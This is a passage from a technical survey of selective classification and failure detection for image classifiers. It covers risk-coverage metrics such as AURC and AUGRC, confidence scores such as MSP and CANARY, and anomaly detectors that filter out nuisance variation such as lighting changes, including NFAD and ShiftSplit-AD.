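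A confidence score need not be a probability. It only has to rank inputs by their true chance of error, provided someone can find the right threshold. Calibration adjusts confidences so that predictions at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but this doesn't ensure a useful ranking. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every input is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for choosing which inputs to decline. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the common calibration methods, which stretch or compress the scores, do little for selective classification because they rarely change the ranking. Calibration still matters if 1 − c itself is the threshold.

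### Grading a ranking

To show how researchers grade a ranking, the table lists ten invented predictions from most to least confident. Each row gives the result of answering that input and all those above it. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs answered, and generalised risk is the same number of errors divided by all ten inputs.

| Rank | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
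|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | wrong | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 30% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.81 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.63 | right | 90% | 11.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 20% | 20% |

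The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A good curve stays near zero and rises only as coverage nears 100%. This one jumps to 50% at the second most confident prediction, which is wrong, and then falls as correct predictions are added. If the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2 and the operator treats each confidence as the true probability of being correct, Chow's rule answers the first seven inputs. The total penalty is 1.6, from one error and three abstentions, compared with 2 for answering all ten inputs.

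The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, here 0.203. It summarises all thresholds, but it depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the classifier. A classifier that makes fewer errors gets a lower AURC even if its confidence is no better at identifying them.

The excess area, e-AURC, is meant to correct for accuracy. It subtracts the AURC of an ideal ordering that puts every error last. For the ten predictions, the ideal selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage, then 11.1% and 20%, which gives an area of 0.031 and an e-AURC of 0.172. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), which introduced the measure, derives the ideal area for a large sample with error rate r:

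r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

E-AURC still depends on a model's accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares two models whose confidence is unrelated to correctness. The model that is wrong 80% of the time has an e-AURC of 0.318, while the one that is wrong 20% of the time has an e-AURC of 0.178. To remove this dependence, *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) divides e-AURC by its value for a random ordering, so that 0 is ideal and 1 is random at any accuracy.

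The ideal ordering may also be unattainable. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: ambiguous inputs, a classifier too weak for the task, a poor ranking, small samples, and other causes such as imperfect training or a shift in the data. Only the poor ranking is due to the score. If two experts would label an image differently, no confidence score can determine in advance whether the classifier's answer will match the recorded label.

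Another weakness of AURC, shared by e-AURC, is that one error near the top of the ranking can dominate the score. In the example, the error at rank 2 accounts for 95% of the AURC because it raises the selective risk in every row from rank 2 on, most of all in the rows with few answers. The total of 0.203 is slightly worse than the average of 0.2 for random orderings. By AUROC, however, the ranking is better than random, since a right prediction outranks a wrong one in 9 of the 16 possible pairs (0.56).

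Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to the use of selective risk. It is the right figure for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. It is the wrong one to average over thresholds, because it leaves out the inputs that the system declines. They average the generalised risk instead, which is the share of all inputs that the classifier both answers and gets wrong. The result, AUGRC, is 0.10 for the ten predictions, against 0.11 for a random ordering. In a large sample with accuracy a,

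AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where AUROC measures how well the score separates right predictions from wrong ones. A more accurate classifier or a better ranking always lowers AUGRC, which is not true of AURC.

The evaluation measure affects which confidence score ranks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method did better on AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking. The rival made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones determined the result. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC penalised the better method largely for the annotators' mistakes.

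### Why MSP is hard to beat

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the oldest score in this field and still the baseline that new scores must outperform. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains why. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, trains a network to estimate the probability of each label given the input. MSP is therefore the network's estimate of the p in Chow's rule, and scores that don't use the softmax discard that estimate.

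On a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.904. The energy score reached 0.821, and the overall size of the feature vector reached 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Energy detected foreign images a little better than MSP on average. In the case examined most closely, where the foreign images were wildlife photographs, its advantage came from giving misclassified familiar images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which helps novelty detection but harms failure detection.

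MSP nevertheless has a blind spot. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe it with a short calculation. Let φ be the feature vector of an input, s(φ) its MSP and g the gradient of s, which is the direction in feature space along which MSP rises fastest. For a small change δ in the features,

s(φ + δ) ≈ s(φ) + g · δ.

If δ is perpendicular to g, the last term is zero and MSP hardly changes. ViT-B/16, a widely used image transformer, has 768 features, so each input has 767 independent directions perpendicular to g. The chest X-ray classifiers described earlier had directions that affected none of their logits. ViT-B/16 may have no such directions, since it has 1,000 outputs for 768 features, but MSP still loses most of the detail by reducing the 1,000 logits to one number.

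The figure of 767 applies equally to any smooth score that is a single number, including the one Shin and Kim propose, so it is not a particular weakness of MSP. It shows only that the features could contain evidence of errors that MSP misses, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### CANARY step by step

Shin and Kim designed CANARY to extract that evidence without changing the classifier. It needs only the classifier's features and training data, plus a labelled validation set from familiar conditions.

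1. Collect the features of all training images that the classifier gets right, and run principal component analysis on them. This finds the directions along which the features vary most. Keep the mean μ and a matrix V with the top 512 directions as its columns.
2. For a new input, remove the part of the feature vector that lies along those directions. What remains is the residual, r = (I − VVᵀ)(φ − μ), where I is the identity matrix. On ViT-B/16 it has 256 dimensions.
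3. Look up the class the classifier predicts. Among the residuals of correctly classified training images of that class, find the 100th nearest to r and record its distance d.
4. Convert d to a percentile. The value s_r is the share of correctly classified validation images with a distance greater than d, so a small s_r marks an unusual input. Convert MSP in the same way to s_m, with a small value for low confidence.
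5. Combine the two as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and decline when S falls below a threshold.

Shin and Kim choose the weight w by cross-validation on the clean validation set, without any shifted images. The chosen weight is 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network.

An input can have an ordinary MSP, with s_m = 0.6, but a residual farther out than 98% of the validation images, so that s_r = 0.02. Exponentiating S gives the weighted geometric mean of these two percentiles, which is 0.51 for ViT-B/16 (w = 0.95) and 0.22 for EfficientNet-B4 (w = 0.70). The unusual residual therefore lowers the combined value slightly from 0.6 on ViT-B/16 and by more than half on EfficientNet-B4. An input farther out than every validation image would have s_r = 0 and a score of minus infinity, so an implementation needs a small floor. Because CANARY merges the two scores into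 one, it needs only one threshold, unlike the two-score, two-threshold rules covered in a later section.

For ViT-B/16, the stored residuals take up about 0.6 GB, and scoring one image adds only about 50 microseconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Most feature distances repeat MSP

Shin and Kim arrived at this design by varying three choices separately: which part of the features to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an input with its predicted class or with the whole training set. They tested each combination alone and with MSP.

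When the feature score was used alone, comparing the input with its predicted class was by far the most valuable choice and raised AUROC by 5.6 points on ViT-B/16. After MSP was added, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network. The proposed explanation is that distance to the predicted class mostly measures how clearly the input belongs to that class, which MSP already captures. A feature score can therefore perform well alone and still add almost nothing to a monitor that uses MSP, so anyone choosing a second score should test it in combination with MSP.

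The remaining 0.2 points matter more under natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, the per-class version still improved on MSP for every network. The version that compared inputs with the whole training set helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it did worse than MSP. Classes whose residuals spread more widely also tend to have more errors, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.64, and pooling all the classes loses this information.

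Shin and Kim argue that a score avoids repeating MSP only if it first removes the main directions of variation. One of their results fits this explanation less well. When they varied the number of directions removed from none to 90% of the total, CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. They reply that combining the score with MSP absorbs the repeated part whether or not the projection has removed it. If so, step 2 saves memory, and the accuracy gain comes from the other steps.

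### How much it helps

Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet, each on 77 shifted test sets: 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity; ImageNet-A; and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones on three of the networks. It includes two other methods, TrustScore and SIRC, which are explained below.

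| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| SIRC (residual version) | 0.847 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The gains over MSP are small. On ViT-B/16 the unrounded figures are 0.8537 and 0.8545. AUGRC, which measures the wrong answers that get through, averaged over all levels of coverage, falls from 98.2 to 98.0 per thousand inputs. On EfficientNet-B4, where MSP is weaker, it falls from 155.3 to 153.3, which is still a difference few operators would notice.

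The better argument for CANARY is that it rarely does worse than MSP. Across five networks and 77 test sets, its e-AURC was no worse than MSP's in 382 of the 385 combinations, and the loss in the other three was negligible. By contrast, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores rank errors above correct predictions more often than not on ViT-B/16, although both do better than chance on the other two networks in the table. CANARY is safe partly because of the weight, since at w = 0.95 the residual can seldom outweigh MSP.

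CANARY tends to add more when MSP has a lower AUROC on ordinary validation images, so an engineer can estimate the benefit in advance. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their final training. The version with a validation AUROC of 0.878 gained 0.08 points under shift, and the one with 0.865 gained 0.42. They call the pattern a law, but it is based on nine ImageNet networks and has no derivation.

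The averages also obscure the cases where CANARY is most useful, because 75 of the 77 test sets are artificial corruptions. On ImageNet-R, CANARY raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC from 0.813 to 0.841. Other scores sometimes do much better on such data, however. fDBD, a detector based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, reached 0.856 on ImageNet-R with ViT-B/16, compared with 0.829 for CANARY. It also did better than CANARY on two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes. But averaged over the 77 test sets, fDBD was worse than MSP on all three networks in the table, so choosing it requires some knowledge of what shift to expect.

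### Inputs that look typical of the wrong class

CANARY still misses errors in which a shifted input resembles a normal member of the wrong class. Suppose dirt on a speed-limit sign makes the 3 in "30" look like an 8, and the classifier predicts "80" with high confidence. The features are close to those of real 80 signs, the residual is ordinary for that class, and both terms of the score are high. The dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats are the same kind of failure.

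Shin and Kim acknowledge this limit and say that it affects only some of the hard natural images, but results on ImageNet-A suggest that the share can be large. With ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC there was 0.554 and CANARY's was 0.556, both little better than guessing. Rearranging the same features is unlikely to help in such cases, but evidence from outside those features might. Shin and Kim suggest checks on the raw input. A map of speed limits would be enough in the case of the dirty sign.

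### SIRC and TrustScore

Two older methods also use features to improve on the classifier's confidence. SIRC, from Xia and Bouganis, starts with MSP (S₁) and adds a second score S₂ that is low for foreign inputs, such as the negative length of a residual like CANARY's. It combines them as

C = −(1 − S₁)(1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))),

where a lies three standard deviations below the average S₂ on familiar data and b is one divided by that standard deviation. For an ordinary input the second factor is about 1.05, so MSP alone decides. Three standard deviations below average the factor is 2, and an MSP of 0.98 counts like one of about 0.96. At five it is 8.4, and the same MSP counts like 0.84. An MSP of 0.9999 barely moves even then, so SIRC rarely catches the most confident errors.

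SIRC is designed to reject both misclassified images of familiar classes and images of new classes. On the 200-class ResNet-50, at a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, the residual version cut the share of new-class images accepted from 43% to 35%. Its AUROC for detecting misclassified familiar images fell by less than 0.2 points. On Shin and Kim's main test sets, which contain no new classes, SIRC was less dependable than CANARY and scored up to 3.9 points below MSP. The main difference between the two methods is that SIRC compares the residual with all the training data, while CANARY compares it with the predicted class. Where new classes are likely, the evidence for SIRC is more relevant than the evidence for CANARY.

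*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces TrustScore, which is computed from the input's distance to training examples instead of the classifier's confidence. The method first discards the most isolated training examples of each class, then divides the input's distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by its distance to the predicted class. A ratio below 1 means that another class is closer, so the prediction may be wrong.

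Under certain assumptions about the data, Jiang and colleagues prove that a high TrustScore means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low one means it probably disagrees. But agreement doesn't make a prediction reliable where even the best classifier often errs. They also found high-dimensional features harder to handle. In Shin and Kim's tests, TrustScore was usually among the best of the scores based on features alone, but it averaged below MSP and lost 13 points of AUROC in its worst result. Because TrustScore is a ratio, it also ignores absolute distance. An input 100 units from the predicted class and 110 from the next gets the same score of 1.1 as an input at distances of 1 and 1.1, although the first input resembles neither class.

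### Training the classifier to know its errors

All of these scores leave the classifier unchanged. An older line of research changes the training to make the classifier's confidence more reliable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits SelectiveNet (2019) as the first network with an architecture built for this purpose. SelectiveNet learns how to classify and when to decline at the same time. FMFP (2022) looks for flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the training loss. This lowers the confidence of wrong predictions more than that of right ones.

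*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) suggests that odd training images can make a network overconfident. One example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". A person might consider "human" and "horse" about equally likely, but the network learns to predict "horse" with 95% confidence. The method separates the vector of logits into its length and direction, and is designed to keep such images from distorting the direction.

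During training, it keeps a queue of feature statistics from 20,000 correctly classified examples. Each new image gets a typicalness τ between 0 and 1, according to how close its own statistics lie to the nearest entry. The training loss is then

τ · L_T + (1 − τ) · L_CE.

L_CE is ordinary cross-entropy. L_T is the same loss with the length of the logit vector fixed at a value between 10 and 100. The value is smaller for more typical images. When the length is fixed at a small value, the network can reduce the loss only by aligning the vector's direction closely with the label. Typical images therefore influence the direction most, while the loss on atypical images can be reduced partly through length. In deployment, the confidence score depends only on the direction.

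On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, typicalness-aware learning raised AUROC for ordinary errors from 0.862 to 0.871 and left accuracy almost unchanged. CANARY adds about as much to EfficientNet-B4 under shift, but typicalness-aware learning requires retraining. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-110, its AUROC for ordinary errors was 0.854, compared with 0.841 for MSP and 0.872 for FMFP. FMFP also had a much lower AURC, partly because it made the classifier more accurate. Typicalness-aware learning was more useful when half the test images were foreign, and combining it with FMFP gave the lowest AURC in that test.

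Later work has moved away from retraining. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that methods such as FMFP are hard to apply to large datasets because they require training from scratch, so it starts from large models already trained on images and text. CANARY also avoids retraining, since it leaves the classifier frozen. Retraining a deployed model changes its predictions as well as its confidence, so a hospital that had validated a classifier would have to validate it again to gain perhaps one point of AUROC.

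## Building a detector that ignores harmless variation

The scores in the previous section evaluate a classifier's predictions, so they do not help with a stand-alone anomaly detector. A different background or a moved camera, like the change of lamp in the factory example, can make such a detector flag parts that have no defects. Engineers call these changes nuisance variation because they alter the features but do not matter to the task.

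PatchCore, a standard detector for factory inspection, can give a flawless part a higher anomaly score when the lighting changes. It uses a pretrained network to convert each small patch of an image into a feature vector, and stores the vectors from normal images. It scores a patch of a new image by its distance to the nearest stored vectors, and the whole image by its highest-scoring patch. A new lamp changes the vectors of all the patches, which can increase these distances.

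### How much of the damage comes from the shift

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, built a dataset of aero-engine blades to measure this problem. Its single-blade part, AeBAD-S, has 521 normal training images and 1,639 test images in four groups. One group matches the training conditions, and the other three change the background, illumination or camera position. PatchCore scored an AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD, the usual inspection benchmark, but averaged only 71.0% on AeBAD-S.

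PatchCore lost 24 of those 28 points without any shift, scoring an AUROC of 75.2% on the group that matches the training conditions. The blades vary in scale and position, whereas the objects in MVTec AD are roughly aligned, and some of the blade defects are tiny. A new background (74.1%) or new illumination (74.6%) made little further difference. Only moving the camera clearly lowered the AUROC further, to 60.1%.

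These figures can also understate the harm. Each comes from comparing normal and defective blades photographed under the same conditions. If a new lamp added the same amount to every score, the AUROC would not change, but every normal blade might cross the threshold. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) reports an extreme case with photographs of bottles. It tested a detector that compares patches much as PatchCore does, with a threshold set to flag 5% of normal images. When Muhamath added random noise to the normal images, the detector flagged all of them.

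### Counting shifted images as normal

Classifier monitors have a similar problem, but standard tests of OOD detection don't measure it. They mix ordinary images of known classes with images of new classes, and leave out known objects under new conditions, such as a blurry photo of a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposed adding such images and counting them as normal, since a good model should generalise to them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a common benchmark, includes this test.

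Two papers report both kinds of test for classifiers trained on ImageNet. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) covers more than twenty scores on a ResNet-50. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) uses a newer network, DINOv2. The paper's own method, OCO, classifies parts of an image separately and checks whether that combination of objects occurred in training. A competing method, OODD, collects unfamiliar-looking features from the test images as they arrive. The table gives AUROC averaged over five sets of new classes.

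| Score | Results from | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Guglielmo and Masana | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| Energy | Guglielmo and Masana | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | Guglielmo and Masana | 82.6% | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis | Guglielmo and Masana | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| OODD | Dai and colleagues | 87.0% | 74.0% |
| OCO | Dai and colleagues | 87.8% | 77.4% |

All six lose at least eight points. Energy and nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP on the standard test but fall slightly behind it on the full-spectrum one. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 43.8%. More than half the time, it rated an image of a known class as more foreign than an image of a new one. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found a similar pattern in satellite and aerial images. Detectors often rejected known classes after a covariate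 shift, and plain MSP did better than most methods that require extra training.

Part of the drop may come from how researchers build the test. The usual full-spectrum test adds sketches and corrupted photographs to the known classes but not to the new ones, so an unusual style becomes a misleading clue. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, divided ImageNet's classes into known and new ones and took both from the same altered collections. They tested nine detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. All nine still lost between 4 and 7 points, and their ranking hardly changed. The best, NegPrompt, fell from 81.0% to 75.1%. These losses are smaller than most in the table, but the detectors are also different.

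A more serious objection is that a full-spectrum test counts a shifted image as normal even if the classifier mislabels it. In one experiment by Dai and colleagues, a classifier for 200 ImageNet classes correctly labeled 94.0% of ordinary images but only 44.8% of those in ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions. A failure detector should flag the other 55%, but the full-spectrum test would count every one of those alarms as false.

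Other studies count shifted images as out-of-distribution, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does with ImageNet-R and the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C. A detector that becomes less sensitive to style tends to improve on benchmarks that count shifted images as in-distribution and get worse on those that count them as out-of-distribution, so a buyer needs to know which rule was used for a published figure.

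The objection about misclassified images does not apply to stand-alone inspection, so AeBAD-S can count every sound blade as normal, whatever the conditions.

### NFAD step by step

*NFAD* (nuisance-filtered anomaly detection; Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) removes nuisance variation from an inspection detector's features after training. The detector has two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is frozen and computes 768 features for each image patch at each of four depths. The student learns from normal images to predict the teacher's features while seeing only 60% of the patches. It has never learned to predict defects, so its predictions tend to be wrong on defective patches. The residual r is the teacher's feature vector for a patch minus the student's prediction.

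The filter works as follows at each depth.

1. Alter normal training images in ways that leave the part itself unchanged. One family of alterations covers brightness, contrast, colour temperature and shading. The other replaces the background with plain colours or noise.
2. Run the original and the altered image through the teacher, and subtract one set of features from the other, patch by patch. The part is the same in both, so its contribution largely cancels. The difference Δz records how the features respond to the alteration.
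3. Average ΔzΔzᵀ over images, alterations and patches, separately for each family. Keep the 16 directions in which the differences are largest. The two families together give a matrix V with 32 perpendicular columns of length one, which span the nuisance subspace.
4. For a new image, remove the part of each residual that lies in this subspace:

r′ = r − VVᵀr.

The detector then scores each patch from what remains and averages the top 1% of pixel scores to score the image. The filter requires no images of defects or of the new conditions, and it adds little computation.

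A two-dimensional example shows the benefit and the cost. Let the first axis be the nuisance direction, so that projection deletes the first coordinate. The score here is simply the length of the residual. (NFAD uses the angle between the two networks' filtered features.)

| Part | Residual | Length before projection | Length after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, usual light | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.4 |
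| Normal, new light | (3, 0.5) | 3.04 | 0.5 |
| Scratched | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 |
| Discoloured | (2.5, 0.3) | 2.52 | 0.3 |

Before projection, the relit normal part scores higher than the scratched one, so any threshold that catches the scratch also flags the normal part. After projection, any threshold between 0.5 and 2 separates them. But projection also removes nearly all of the signal from the discoloured part, which stood out clearly under the usual light (2.52 against 0.45) and now has the lowest score in the table.

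### A separate rule for locating defects

An inspector may also want a map of where the defect is. Removing the whole nuisance subspace can delete evidence at that spot, so Cao and colleagues filter the map more cautiously. They rely on the fact that a new lamp affects the whole image, while a scratch affects only a few patches.

The method first measures how unaltered normal images vary along each column of V by dividing the variance of the image averages by the variance over all patches. A ratio near 1 means the patches in an image shift together in that direction, as they do when the lighting changes, and a ratio near 0 means the variation is local. The quarter of the directions with the lowest ratios stays in the residual.

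The second precaution depends on the image being inspected. Let eₚ be the score of patch p before projection and P the number of patches. The spread of the evidence is

φ = (Σₚ eₚ)² / (P Σₚ eₚ²).

If m of the P patches score equally and the rest score zero, φ is m/P. The detector divides φ by its median over normal training images, caps the result at 1, and removes that fraction of the nuisance part. If the median is 0.5 and 10 of an image's 196 patches score equally while the rest score zero, φ is about 0.05, so the detector removes about a tenth of the nuisance part.

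The gain from this extra machinery is small. On AeBAD-S, it raised pixel-level AUROC from 94.4% under plain projection to 94.9%. A second measure, of how well the map covers each defect, stayed at 90.6% on AeBAD-S and fell from 92.5% to 92.1% on MVTec AD.

### Defects lie in the same directions

Projection would be ideal if nuisance variation filled V and defects lay outside it. Cao and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of a residual's energy, meaning its squared length, that lies inside V:

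f = ‖VVᵀr‖² / ‖r‖².

In the example above, f is 0.97 for the relit normal part, 0.2 for the scratched part and 0.99 for the discoloured one. For a random 32-dimensional subspace of the 768 features, f would average 32/768, or about 0.042.

On AeBAD-S, the average share inside V was nearly the same for defective patches (0.420) and normal ones (0.421), and both were ten times the chance level. The share was higher for defective patches than for normal ones on MVTec AD (0.465 against 0.392) and on VisA, another inspection benchmark (0.365 against 0.315).

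Equal shares could arise because a new lamp affects defective and normal patches alike. To cancel that common part, Cao and colleagues subtracted the average normal residual from the average defective one, which gives the direction that separates the two groups. The share of its squared length that lies inside V was 0.581 on AeBAD-S, 0.642 on MVTec AD and 0.485 on VisA. They conclude that the direction of a residual cannot be used to tell whether it comes from a nuisance or a defect.

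That claim is a little too strong, because a detector can still use the 42% of the separating direction on AeBAD-S that lies outside V. The chance level is also easy to exceed, because V contains the directions in which the features move most, and a defect may well move them in those directions too. Cao and colleagues also built V from the directions in which features vary most within unaltered normal images, and defect detection on AeBAD-S was almost as good (90.5% against 91.0%). The 32 directions may therefore be less specific to lighting and background than the name "nuisance subspace" suggests.

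### Why projection still helped

NFAD reached an image AUROC of 91.0% on AeBAD-S, the highest of the nine detectors compared. Without projection, it scored 86.7%, while PatchCore scored 68.5%. Most of NFAD's lead over PatchCore therefore comes from the underlying detector, and projection adds 4.3 points.

Those points need explaining if defects and nuisances overlap so much. Within each of the four groups, projection shrank the residuals of defective and normal patches by similar proportions, so defective residuals were about twice as large as normal ones both before and after. But projection removes more from images that the conditions have displaced further. It removed 52% of the energy of normal residuals under new backgrounds and 44% under new illumination, compared with 40% in the unshifted group.

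Projection makes normal images more alike. Before projection, a typical residual on a normal patch was 23% larger under new backgrounds than in the unshifted group. Afterwards it was 10% larger. For new illumination, the excess fell from 20% to 16%. Images within a group also differ in how much nuisance variation they contain, so projection can improve the ranking within a group too. For example, an odd reflection on a sound blade may be less likely to outrank a deep scratch on a well-lit one. The 91.0% is an average of this within-group ranking performance.

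None of the alterations that produced V changed the camera position, and the excess for normal patches stayed at 10% in images taken from a new position. NFAD's AUROC was also lowest on these images, at 86.0%, compared with 95.6% for new backgrounds and 91.7% for new illumination.

### When projection would not help

Projection helps little where conditions don't change, adding 0.7 points on MVTec AD and 0.3 on VisA. It also can't keep a defect detectable if the evidence for it lies almost entirely inside V, as with the discoloured part.

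On AeBAD-S, removing more directions improved detection for whole images but made the map cover defects less well. With 8, 16 and 32 directions removed per family, image AUROC rose from 89.8% to 91.0% to 91.4%, while the coverage score fell from 91.1% to 90.8% to 90.0%. An engineer who needs the map should remove fewer directions than one who only needs to reject parts.

Severe changes still greatly reduce detection performance, even with projection. Cao and colleagues corrupted the test images of VisA, where the detector scores 98.8% on clean images. Under the strongest contrast change they tested, AUROC was 71.0% without projection and 75.6% with it. Projection raised AUROC by 4.5 points under strong random noise, though V was not built to cover noise, and by only 1.4 points under strong brightness changes, which V was built to cover. So an engineer cannot predict the gain just from whether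 V was built to cover a change.

The effect of projection also depends on the base detector. Applied to PatchCore, projection raised AUROC on AeBAD-S from 68.5% to 70.0% with 16 directions per family, but lowered it to 67.7% with 64. It lowered the AUROC of UniAD, a detector designed for many kinds of product, from 56.0% to 51.9%. Cao and colleagues attribute this drop to UniAD's joint training, which prevents a separate nuisance subspace for each object. That explanation is hard to reconcile with AeBAD-S, which contains only one kind of object.

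### Filtering without a list of alterations

ShiftSplit-AD, Muhamath's method, tries to find the nuisance in the test image itself. It stacks the residuals of the image's 256 patches as the rows of a matrix R, then looks for two matrices L and S that minimise

½‖R − L − S‖² + λ_L‖L‖_* + λ_S Σᵢ‖Sᵢ‖.

The second term is a penalty that limits L to a few patterns shared by many patches. The third keeps most rows of S at zero. L is meant to capture a broad change, such as a new lamp, while S captures a defect confined to a few patches. The detector scores the image from S alone.

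On AeBAD-S this raised AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%. AUROC rose by between 10 and 13 points for three of the four defect types, but fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for "breakdown", which is damage from objects such as hail or birds. On clean images of four MVTec AD products, where there was no shift to remove, average AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.3%.

Muhamath's analysis of the bottle images helps explain the losses. Reproducing 90% of the energy in R took an average of 48 independent patterns for noisy normal images and 43 for defective images. Defects are at least as easy to summarise with shared patterns as noise is, so L absorbs part of them too. Giving L a quarter of the weight in the score brought the MVTec AD average back to 97.4% but cut AeBAD-S to 70.8%. Muhamath advises against scoring from S alone by default, but suggests it where normal validation images show that a shift is causing false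 alarms.

### Augmentation and invariant training

The older approach is to train the detector on harmless variation. With augmentation, engineers add altered copies of normal images to the training data. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a PatchCore-style detector stores the original normal part at (0, 0) and the relit normal part at (3, 0.5). The scratched part keeps its score of 2.24, because the original normal part is still its nearest neighbour. The discoloured part's score falls from 2.52 to 0.54, because its nearest neighbour is now the relit part. If the detector stores normal parts at many brightness levels along the first axis, the discoloured part's score approaches 0.3, as it did under projection.

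Invariant training acts on the features. ADShift (2023) trains on altered normal images and pulls their features towards those of the originals. FiCo (2025) builds on ADShift and filters out information specific to one set of conditions. Invariant Anomaly Detection adds a penalty that favours features which stay partly the same across environments. Some general techniques, such as domain-adversarial training, suppress whatever reveals the environment an image came from, but they need images labelled by environment. All of these methods build tolerance of harmless variation into the network, so changing that tolerance means retraining, whereas NFAD can remove more or fewer directions after training.

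A detector trained to tolerate synthetic changes may not tolerate real ones. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, FiCo scored 75.7% on AeBAD-S, while RD4AD, a plain detector of the type FiCo extends, scored 81.1%.

Zhang and colleagues' method, MMR, hides 40% of the patches in each normal training image and learns to predict their features from the visible patches. They reason that a new lamp changes the whole image but largely preserves how one part of a blade relates to another. MMR averaged 84.7% on AeBAD-S, compared with PatchCore's 71.0%. Its AUROC was 5.7 points lower with the moved camera than with no shift, while PatchCore's was 15.1 points lower. MMR also scored 10 points higher than PatchCore with no shift, so only part of its advantage comes from tolerating new conditions. NFAD's student learns from masked images in much the same way.

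### Someone has to say what is harmless

Each of these methods requires someone to judge which variation is harmless before the new conditions arrive. In NFAD and augmentation, that judgement is the list of alterations. In invariant training, it is the choice of environments; in ShiftSplit-AD, the assumption that harmless changes are broad and defects are local; and in a full-spectrum benchmark, the choice of which images count as normal. Outlier exposure instead requires someone to choose a set of images that the model should treat as foreign.

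Whether a variation is harmless depends on the product. A slight yellow tint on a metal blade may come only from a changed lamp, but on white enamel it may be the defect. NFAD's standard alterations include a warmer colour temperature, so an enamel factory that used them unchanged could make its detector ignore yellowing. The factory should drop that alteration and keep its lighting constant instead.

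An engineer with even a few examples of real defects can check for this by computing the share f for each one. Projection would hide the defects whose share is close to 1. The check doesn't cover defects that nobody has seen yet, which are the main reason for using an anomaly detector. Harmless changes that nobody listed can also still cause false alarms, as a new camera angle does for NFAD. Another kind of method learns the correction from the new conditions once they appear. SPARC, which Muhamath describes, estimates its nuisance directions from up to eight images in the incoming batch, after somebody has verified that those images are normal.

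## Recalibrating a detector when conditions change

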